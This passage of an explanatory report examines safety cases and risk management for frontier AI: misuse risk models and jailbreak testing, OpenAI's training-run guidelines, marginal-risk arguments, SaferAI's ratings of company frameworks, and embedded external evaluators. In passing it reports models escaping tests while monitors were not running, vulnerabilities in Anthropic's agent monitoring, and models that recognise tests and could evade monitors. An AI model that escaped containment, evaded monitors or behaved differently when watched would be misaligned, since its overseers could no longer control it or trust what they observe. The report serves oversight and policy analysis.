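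*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this once for the protected model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

This is more realistic than the worked example, in which safeguards stop a fixed share of attempts and have no effect on the rest. It allows for attackers who keep trying, and it shows why the time testers need to find a jailbreak is relevant to risk. A safeguard that delays the attacker by one day, only once, gives little protection, but a delay that recurs with every question may make the whole project unattractive.

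Much of the case concerns the quality of the attackers. On average, they should be more competent than the novices they represent, and they should have at least the same resources, including the means to buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer pays them well for success and ensures that they own no shares in the company. It also doesn't train the model on their attacks, beyond the routine fixes it would make for any discovered jailbreak, because the safeguards might otherwise work only against this team.

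After release, the attacks continue, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is fast enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The yearly risk takes about three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to use the help, so a one-month response is fast enough.

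That conclusion depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that take only a few requests or a few days, so their case leaves out much of what a model such as Astra might do for a skilled hacker. They also concentrate on novices who use the developer's own service. Their claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests partly on the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. For a valuable model, that judgement needs its own containment case. In the worked example, a 1% chance of theft accounts for half the risk.

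The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped write the example, also publishes general guidance. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Clymer and colleagues follow this plan. They state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather and assess evidence in two further steps, and assemble the argument. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* stresses that this is only one possible kind of case. A developer could instead argue that society has become better at withstanding the attack, for instance because operators have used AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the worked example, this would reduce the one percentage point that the model adds to each attempt.

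### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In a case for a training run, the main threat is the model itself, and nobody can use a count of past attempts to estimate how often it will try to escape. The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 therefore describe practices that a case should document. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, explains that the case has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring.

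For alignment training, OpenAI wants people and automated systems to review the training data. It also uses AI agents to find and repair tasks in which a model could score highly by cheating. The containment and monitoring requirements resemble the controls OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. They include an automatic stop if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

These layers can also fail for the same reason. The guidelines ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour. Such a model could appear well aligned and also avoid setting off the monitor during a staged escape, so one ability would undermine two parts of the case. The best protection is containment that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

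Two of the procedures would improve almost any safety case. After the case is finished, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. This helps to counter bias, since the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. OpenAI also requires a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a previously unknown security flaw, might invalidate the case.

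As 卜 describes them, the guidelines set no maximum level of risk for a run. People at a company could follow all of them and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The guidelines leave that decision to the senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but outsiders learn little from it about how much risk a run carries.

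### What a sound case should state

Whatever method a developer uses, readers should be able to find these things in its case:

- The assumptions, with the evidence for each and the effect on the result if it is wrong. Clymer and colleagues list six for their risk model, including that attempts are independent and that a fixed number occur each year. They concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk.
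- A realistic attacker. The case should cover the most capable people it needs to stop and explain why the testers were at least as good. It should also allow for attackers who learn from failure, share their discoveries and have longer than the testers had.
- Failures that several measures share. The developer should give the pass rate for the whole system, and the rate at which attacks that beat one layer also beat the next.
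- A margin between the estimated risk and the tolerance.
- The signs that would make the developer withdraw the case. In the worked example, forty attempts a year is between three and four a month. If the monitors found ten in one month, the developer would have good reason to think its estimate too low. Other signs could be a universal jailbreak that stays open for more than a set number of days, a break-in near the weights or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

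*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers often leave out the margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. The margin in the worked example is only 0.002 attacks a year, and an increase of half a percentage point in the risk of theft would use it up.

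Another omission is the total risk across different dangers. Ziosi and colleagues note that frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, with no clear rule for combining them. If a model had ten separate routes to catastrophe, each with an estimated risk of 0.008 a year, every route would fall within a tolerance of 0.01. Together, though, they would produce a catastrophe about once every twelve years. The developer should therefore set a tolerance for the whole model and divide it among the routes.

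Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood faults, and a case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. A long, orderly document may make such a danger easier to overlook. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how researchers have built these cases, accepts that they are useful for deployment decisions but argues that they need to cover a system's whole life. This seems right, because an argument that was sound at release can fail when someone connects the model to a new tool. The withdrawal signs are the best defence, provided the developer looks for them and acts on them.

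### The argument from marginal risk

The worked example compares the risk from the developer's model with the risk if attackers had no such model. If a competitor has published the weights of an equally capable model, all forty attackers can get unrestricted help, and the added risk is already 0.4 attacks a year. Relaxing the first developer's safeguards would then add almost no further risk.

The argument is valid in this situation because the same person would carry out the same attack with either model. It doesn't work for harms that add up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of harmful health advice, which will probably become more common as more people use unsafe models. The argument also doesn't work for a model that might escape, because a competitor's badly contained model does not make a second one any safer.

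*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, rejects marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI companies to a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would also give grounds to condemn that laboratory, because its accidents would come on top of everyone else's. It adds a risk of about 11% a year however many other careless laboratories exist. The post is right that the argument is commonly abused, but the error is to treat a risk that adds to existing risks as if it replaced one of them.

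Even for misuse, the developer has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that its safeguards are weaker and that the total risk won't rise. Williams and colleagues explain why each is hard to establish. Companies struggle to measure their own models' dangerous abilities, competitors' public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated, and outsiders can't see some safeguards. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. The developer is likely to err in its own favour, because it saves money if it concludes that the competitor's model is dangerous and badly protected.

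The most serious problem appears when several companies use the argument at once. Suppose two companies have equally capable models without safeguards. Each can truthfully say that adding safeguards would achieve almost nothing while the other model has none. Each therefore has a marginal risk close to zero, yet the world faces 0.4 attacks a year, forty times the tolerance. If both companies added adequate safeguards, nearly all of that risk would disappear. Neither company's marginal risk shows this, so a regulator, or the companies by agreement, would have to look at the total.

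Standards can also fall gradually if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one. If each model adds 0.009 attacks a year, each stays under a tolerance of 0.01, but the total reaches 0.018 by the second model. Comparing that model with a world without modern AI would show that the total exceeds the tolerance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they use this baseline or compare new models with the most dangerous ones already available. Williams and colleagues add that standards could fall suddenly if one careless release leads many companies to lower their protections at once.

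*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends reporting increases in risk as absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It generally favours using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for harms that only AI could cause. But it warns that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

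A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to decide which safeguards are worthwhile today. It should also publish the absolute risk, measured from a fixed baseline, and restore any safeguards it dropped because of a competitor's model if that model becomes unavailable or better protected. Models with open weights often can't be withdrawn or better protected, because copies remain in circulation, so published weights are a much stronger reason to rely on marginal risk than a competitor's faulty filter, which may soon be fixed.

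### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody has measured the forty serious attempts a year or the one-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe, so a critic could say that the calculation turns guesses into an answer that looks precise. Ziosi and colleagues, who share part of this concern, note that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that dangers such as loss of control have little relevant history.

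One reply is to use ranges instead of single figures. The developer can then vary one estimate at a time to see how much the answer changes. The table does this for the case with independent layers, where the total was 0.008.

| Estimate | Total if it is half as large | Total if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year (40) | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Added chance of success per attempt (1 point) | 0.004 | 0.016 |
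| Yearly chance of theft (1%) | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Attempts that each layer misses (10%) | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Doubling any one of these estimates takes the total above 0.01, and estimates of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The developer therefore hasn't shown that its measures are sufficient, even though its best estimate is within the tolerance.

The exercise also helps the developer decide what to do next. Its best estimate of the risk needs to be below 0.0025 to leave room for both the number of attempts and the added chance of success to double. Theft alone contributes 0.004, so even perfect filters would not be enough, and the developer has to improve its security or build a less capable model. But this conclusion depends on the estimate of forty attempts. If the estimate were below 25 attempts, theft would contribute less than 0.0025, and good enough filters could keep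 the total below that level.

Where data are missing, developers can have experts estimate each step of an attack separately, as Campos and colleagues suggest. Experts find it easier to judge whether a model helps someone write a convincing phishing message than to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied such a method to nine types of cyberattack.

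Experts who have read the same papers may all overlook the same route to harm, so agreement among their estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Ziosi and colleagues think the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI are underexplored. A developer should survey some experts who doubt that its model is safe, and publish the spread of all the answers as well as the average.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but believe it is generally better than no model. A developer without a calculation still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and its guesses about attackers are then harder to challenge. Clymer and colleagues also warn against making every assumption pessimistic, because a company that keeps raising false alarms will burden itself unnecessarily and may start ignoring them.

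The replies are strongest for misuse by people, where experts can study past attacks and test each step. They are much weaker for a model that might act against its developer. A single yearly probability for that risk would reflect little more than the general outlook of the people who estimated it. The developer would do better to put numbers only on what it can test, such as the share of staged escapes that its monitor misses. If the estimated range for any risk extends above the tolerance, the developer should treat the measures as insufficient until it has better evidence or stronger protection.

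## How well do published frameworks meet these criteria?

No published framework comes close to meeting all of these criteria. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

SaferAI scored published frameworks on 65 criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers finding the dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers setting tolerances, capability thresholds and control targets. Risk treatment covers the measures and later checks on models and safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score, and criteria within a group carry different weights.

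A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately well, and 100% if SaferAI sees almost nothing to improve. The other possible scores are 10, 25, 75 and 90%. Optional wording such as "may" scores lower than a commitment such as "will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, with quotations and suggested improvements, so companies can dispute specific judgments.

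These ratings are based only on the published frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used model cards and research papers, but these may describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat. Using them also favours large companies, which publish more. The drawback of relying only on frameworks is that a company with excellent security gets no credit for measures its framework doesn't describe.

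The standard is deliberately demanding, because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that had decades to develop their practices. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic takes a third of the precautions it should. A fairer comparison may be with what other AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. (Their abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses the best single company's score for one group instead of the combined best.)

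### Scores on the measures

Risk treatment scores ranged from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic, with a median of 21%. Combining the best practices would again give 54%. Containment and deployment measures each make up 17.5% of the risk treatment score, assurance processes 15%, and monitoring the remaining 50%. Monitoring here includes repeating capability tests, checking that protections still work, publishing the results and searching for new risks.

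| Company | Containment | Deployment | Assurance | Monitoring | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 14% | 51% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 30% | 39% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% | 2% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 8% | 24% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 22% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 5% | 29% | 28% | 18% |
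| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 10% | 8% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% | 7% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

The overall score is a poor guide to a company's measures, because the three kinds of measure together make up only an eighth of it. If xAI adopted Amazon's entire security description, its containment score would rise from 0% to 74%, but its overall score would rise only from 16% to about 19%, which would still put it ahead of Amazon.

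Containment scores vary far more than deployment scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established practices from ordinary computer security, whereas safeguards against misuse of AI have no such precedent. The best-practice calculation supports this. A company that copied its rivals' best commitments would score 74% on containment but only 40% on deployment, a score three companies have already reached. Those three would gain little from copying other companies' deployment commitments, so better ones will have to come from new work.

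Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40% on deployment, although their texts differ considerably. Anthropic described its safeguards for less dangerous models in detail, but for ASL-3 it mostly described the outcomes its safeguards should achieve. OpenAI listed potential safeguards without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed only measures it might use. SaferAI gave all three 50% for precision, which seems generous to Google DeepMind because optional wording is supposed to lower a score.

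### How one score is put together

SaferAI scores a company's containment measures on three things. *P* is how precisely the framework defines them, *S* is how well it shows that they are sufficient for the control target, and *V* is how strong its arrangements are for outside verification. The containment score is whichever is larger:

0.6*P* + 0.4*S*, or *V*.

Anthropic got 50% for precision, because its policy gave details for ASL-2 security in six areas but only broad outcomes for ASL-3. It got 25% for proof of sufficiency, because it promised to test its security but offered no advance evidence that the measures would meet the target. The first expression is therefore

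0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40.

Anthropic scored 25% for outside verification because it planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory. That is below 40%, so it does not change the containment score of 40%.

SaferAI scores deployment measures by the same formula. Outside verification raised none of the 24 scores for containment and deployment. Under the formula, a company with excellent outside checks can earn full marks without describing its measures in public, which is sensible. But modest outside checks add nothing to the score of a reasonable plan, even though they make the plan more believable.

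### Why Amazon scored high and xAI low

Amazon's framework scored 90% for precision because it describes the company's security in detail, over several pages that include an appendix. Engineers who work with the models must belong to the right permission groups and "authenticate with hardware security tokens". The computers that train and run the models are on isolated networks, and even temporary copies of model data must stay encrypted.

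Amazon's framework got 50% for proof of sufficiency, the highest score on that criterion. Amazon uses mathematical proofs to check critical security software, and "any code update that fails to pass a proof is rejected". Such a proof can show that an encryption program does what its designers intended, but not that nobody will bribe an employee who has legitimate access. Even the best evidence in the twelve frameworks therefore covers only part of the problem.

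xAI wrote that its security standards were sufficient to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". It also mentioned measures against distillation, but it didn't describe any of these protections, and SaferAI gave it 0% for precision. By the wording of SaferAI's own scale, 10% would have been more accurate, because 0% is for a criterion that a framework doesn't mention at all. The difference would barely affect xAI's overall score.

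xAI's sentence does contain something that Amazon's pages lack, which is a class of attacker. Amazon promised to prevent "unauthorized access to model weights" by malicious actors, without specifying how capable those actors might be. SaferAI nevertheless scored Amazon's security target at 50% and xAI's at 25%. One of its objections to xAI was that the company described what it had already done and promised nothing for more dangerous models. Amazon's text has a similar gap, as it doesn't explain how security would change once a model crossed a threshold. SaferAI assumed that the measures would apply to every model.

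SaferAI made no such assumption about Amazon's deployment measures, which got 25% for precision. Amazon listed reviews of training data, refusal training, filters and procedures for incidents, but didn't link them to particular dangers. The different treatment is defensible because encryption protects the weights whatever the model can do, while a filter for biological weapons content won't stop the model from helping with a cyberattack.

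### Targets and proof

Companies that set clear security targets often described few measures for meeting them, and the reverse was also common. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got the highest score for security targets stated in words, 90%, but only 50% for the precision of its measures. Its target at one level is that theft by any malicious person or organisation, including a state, must be "highly unlikely". Meta got 75% for its targets and 10% for its measures. OpenAI got 10% for its target and 50% for its measures, because it listed controls without stating how much protection would be enough.

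Numerical targets were even rarer. On numerical security targets, Google DeepMind scored 50% because it used RAND's security levels, Anthropic scored 10%, and every other company scored 0%. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for deployment measures, for which Stelling and colleagues wanted thresholds such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%.

xAI's 0% on this criterion is debatable. Its rule that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions amounts to a required refusal rate above 95%. SaferAI counted the rule as a measure of how dangerous the model is, not of how well its safeguards work, because the same test seemed to serve both purposes. Even there, xAI earned only 10%. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that rates AI companies, was more favourable. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits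 xAI with quantitative thresholds, while objecting that its framework doesn't specify which protections follow when a model crosses one.

The objection is fair. Outsiders also can't check the one-in-twenty figure, because xAI measures it with an internal benchmark that its framework doesn't describe in detail. But xAI did set a number, so a score above 0% would have been reasonable. Even 50% for a numerical deployment target would have added less than half a point to xAI's overall score.

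None of the twelve companies proved that its containment or deployment measures were sufficient. On deployment, six companies shared the top score of 25%, mostly for promising some kind of test. Meta committed to attack testing only for models it was not considering for external release.

SaferAI's standard of proof is experiments showing in advance that, for example, a certain amount of refusal training achieves 99.9% resistance to jailbreaks. This is hard to show for a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can test the method on its current model and can test most of its security before the next model arrives. The low scores therefore reflect both gaps in the science and tests that developers could have run but didn't.

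Protections also need checking after release, and some promises to do this became weaker. In its second framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases in response to new attack tests and revised threat models. In the third, it said it might update them "if deemed necessary". SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score because of this change, and gave Amazon and xAI 0% for monitoring whether their safeguards remained effective.

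### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI checked whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company could score well with a capability threshold that was far too high, or with auditors who lacked the necessary expertise. The containment criteria also mostly cover information security. A framework could apparently get full marks on them without mentioning a sandbox, so Amazon's 74% is no evidence that Amazon could contain a model that tried to escape.

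The scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises either. xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also note that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published a month after the model's release. Other companies may do more than they write down, so the study can't distinguish a careful company with a vague framework from a careless one.

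This creates an awkward incentive for companies to leave promises in place that they don't expect to keep, because withdrawing them will lose points. In its analysis of Anthropic's revised policy, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company won't follow in practice. SaferAI's method can't award points for that honesty, although Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for explaining the change.

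The boundaries between scores are a matter of judgement. If SaferAI had considered Anthropic's containment measures "well addressed" instead of "moderately addressed", the measures' precision score would have been 75% and the containment score would have been 55% instead of 40%. The overall score would have risen by only about 0.7 points, but a single judgement could still account for most of a one-point lead, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, so a lead that small means very little. The two reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the frameworks separately.

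SaferAI has a stake in the results. Several of the study's authors helped write the risk-management framework that the criteria come from. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which finished third overall and second on governance. The study discloses this, and G42's score of 2% on assurance processes does not look like favouritism. The more likely problem is that G42 had advice from people who knew SaferAI's standards for a good framework, so its score might reflect how well it followed that advice more than how well it manages risk.

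The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI released an earlier version of the ratings in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered, and rescored companies that changed their frameworks during the study. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was replaced in February 2026. Version 2.2 scored 50% for its commitment to pause if protections fell short, and the new policy dropped the general form of that commitment. If the score on this criterion fell to 10%, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points overall, more than its lead over OpenAI. Other parts of the new policy, such as the regular Risk Reports, might offset some of that loss. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

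### Where the raters disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses a less mechanical method. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Besides the frameworks, they could consider research papers, news reports, test results and companies' survey answers. Each expert graded only some of the areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

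One of the six areas is safety frameworks. Its four indicators correspond to SaferAI's four groups, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence. The grades were:

- **Anthropic:** B−
- **OpenAI:** C+
- **Google DeepMind:** C
- **Meta:** C−
- **xAI:** D
- **Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai:** D−
- **DeepSeek and Mistral:** F

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a framework. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so xAI's framework earned it a rating only one step higher than theirs.

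Of the five companies that both organisations rated, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and xAI last in both rankings. The rankings are only partly independent, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. However, the experts judged newer documents, and their evidence, which ran to 3 June 2026, included Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause. The institute criticised that decision and recommended reversing it, but its experts still ranked Anthropic's framework first.

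The two organisations disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. In its overall grades for 2026, the institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, a third rating project, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each rater counts. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and looking for new ones after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording. Other raters also give credit for safety research and model cards. That extra credit explains much of the gap in the overall grades, but Google DeepMind also scored slightly higher than Meta when the institute's experts graded only the frameworks.

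The weights probably explain part of the rest. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind higher than Meta on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, and lower on the other three groups. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total instead of 25%, and the other groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. An expert who cared most about the actual protections could therefore accept all of SaferAI's scores and still prefer Google DeepMind's framework.

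SaferAI's score of 25% for the precision of Google DeepMind's containment measures is also open to question. SaferAI credited the company's use of RAND's levels under targets rather than precision, but RAND lists measures for each level, so citing a level partly specifies the measures. Raising the score to 50% would add about 0.7 points to Google DeepMind's total and remove most of Meta's lead.

Neither ranking is much help in judging whether a company's weights are safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true.

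## Who verifies the measures, and what does the law require?

Someone working inside a company can check things that readers of its reports have to take on trust, such as whether a monitor is switched on. Verifying a measure takes four separate checks: whether it exists, whether it holds up under attack, whether it keeps working after launch, and whether the company follows its own procedure.

| Check | Who does it now | Access it needs |
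|---|---|---|
| The measure exists and covers what the company claims | Internal security staff, outside security auditors and, since March 2026, a few assessors working inside companies | Settings, permission records and logs, and staff who can explain them |
| It works under attack | Internal red teams, paid testing companies, bug-bounty participants, government institutes | The safeguards customers will face and, ideally, a version of the model without them |
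| It still works months later | Mostly the developer, with some help from bug-bounty participants | Continuing access, records of changes, and old attacks to rerun |
| The company kept its own procedure | Internal compliance staff and, at Anthropic, an outside reviewer about once a year | Minutes, decision records, unredacted reports and interviews |

Even when a measure exists, its coverage is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitors but wasn't running them on the tests from which its models escaped. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.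 A tester with an ordinary customer account would have had little chance of finding it.

Most outside evaluators have nevertheless worked through an external interface, much as customers do. This access is well suited to testing refusal training and filters, but it reveals almost nothing about the encryption of the weights or the strength of a sandbox. A company can therefore get excellent results from a bug bounty on its chatbot while its containment remains untested.

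Whether a measure still works later gets the least outside attention. Developers often change their models' tools, permissions and monitoring, and any change can disable a protection that passed its test. Suppose faults appear at random times and someone checks every *T* months. A fault will then be *T*/2 months old, on average, at the next check. If each check misses it with probability *m*, the average time to discovery is

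*T*/2 + *mT*/(1 − *m*).

If a yearly check catches every fault, it finds each one an average of six months after it arises. A quarterly check that misses 30% of faults takes about 2.8 months, and would be as slow as the yearly check only if it missed 60%. Frequency therefore matters more than thoroughness over a wide range of miss rates. These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, but a fault that reviewers don't know how to look for could survive any number of checks.

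Compliance with procedure is the easiest thing to audit, but it is the weakest evidence of safety. For example, an auditor can confirm from meeting minutes that the right people approved a release, even if its safeguards were poor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It promises to keep its practices in line with the measures they describe or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Each report covers the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a protection the day after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater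 risks of sabotage or automated research.

Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate research would not trigger a review. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, which partly makes up for the narrow trigger. Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review, but calls this an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

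The terms of a compulsory review are good. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company has legal reasons to withhold, and they may publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic handled the review. The timing is worse, because reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so the review may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to change this order.

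About once a year, another outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time but would have no mandate to judge whether the classifiers worked well. Anthropic's own staff may be a stronger check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and any employee can report suspected violations anonymously.

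OpenAI's framework leaves more to the company's discretion than Anthropic's policy does. It promises that third parties will evaluate models "when available and feasible", a phrase that sets no frequency and gives evaluators no right to publish. In practice, OpenAI has done more than its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks it first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse set of external testers. But OpenAI could cut back this testing without clearly breaking its framework, whereas Anthropic would have to amend its policy to avoid a required review.

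### Assessors inside the company

External testers usually examine a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for signs of scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work continuously in the developer's offices, with the same access as its risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would examine how well the developer monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not findings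 just because it disliked them. Serious concerns that it failed to resolve would go to its board.

Other industries already accept on-site inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. The main federal bank regulator keeps examiners inside the largest banks.

AI companies have so far allowed much less. METR's work at Anthropic involved one person. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

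In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

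NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears to offer much more restricted access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. OpenAI has still agreed to one valuable term in the pilot. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team could not see.

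**Independence.** Evaluators who need a company's permission to work have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and after years in its offices they may come to share its assumptions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that no frontier company own or govern the evaluators or pay them according to their findings. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that several evaluation organisations work at each company. These conditions protect evaluators from financial pressure better than from losing access, because a company can still end a voluntary arrangement.

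This problem would get worse if contracts let companies withdraw before the evaluators publish, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as a possible way to reassure developers. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 50 of 100 assessments, and companies withdraw from half of those 50. Only 25 of the 75 published reports would then describe a serious problem, so the industry would look safer than it was.

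Evaluators who work in a developer's office will see trade secrets and overhear conversations unrelated to their work. The remedies are fairly ordinary and include company laptops, supervised rooms, checks on any notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With these in place, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor.

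The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and the same could happen to an evaluator's findings. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, only companies that accept it run this risk.

**Supply of evaluators.** METR took part in both early engagements and is also in OpenAI's new pilots, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If six developers each hosted a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, for each of GovAI's three subjects, they would need 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 full-time evaluators. Although small for the industry, that number is large for the non-profits that now do most of the work and compete with AI companies to hire the same people.

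Even a well-staffed, independent team might change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. GovAI's proposal relies on publication and appeals to the board, and gives evaluators no power to stop a training run.

### What the law demands of the measures

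The American state laws require developers to publish their own standard of protection and follow it. European law partly does the same and partly sets the standard itself.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the level of protection | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026 | The law sets general duties; the developer chooses the exact level within limits | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
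| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | $1 million per violation |
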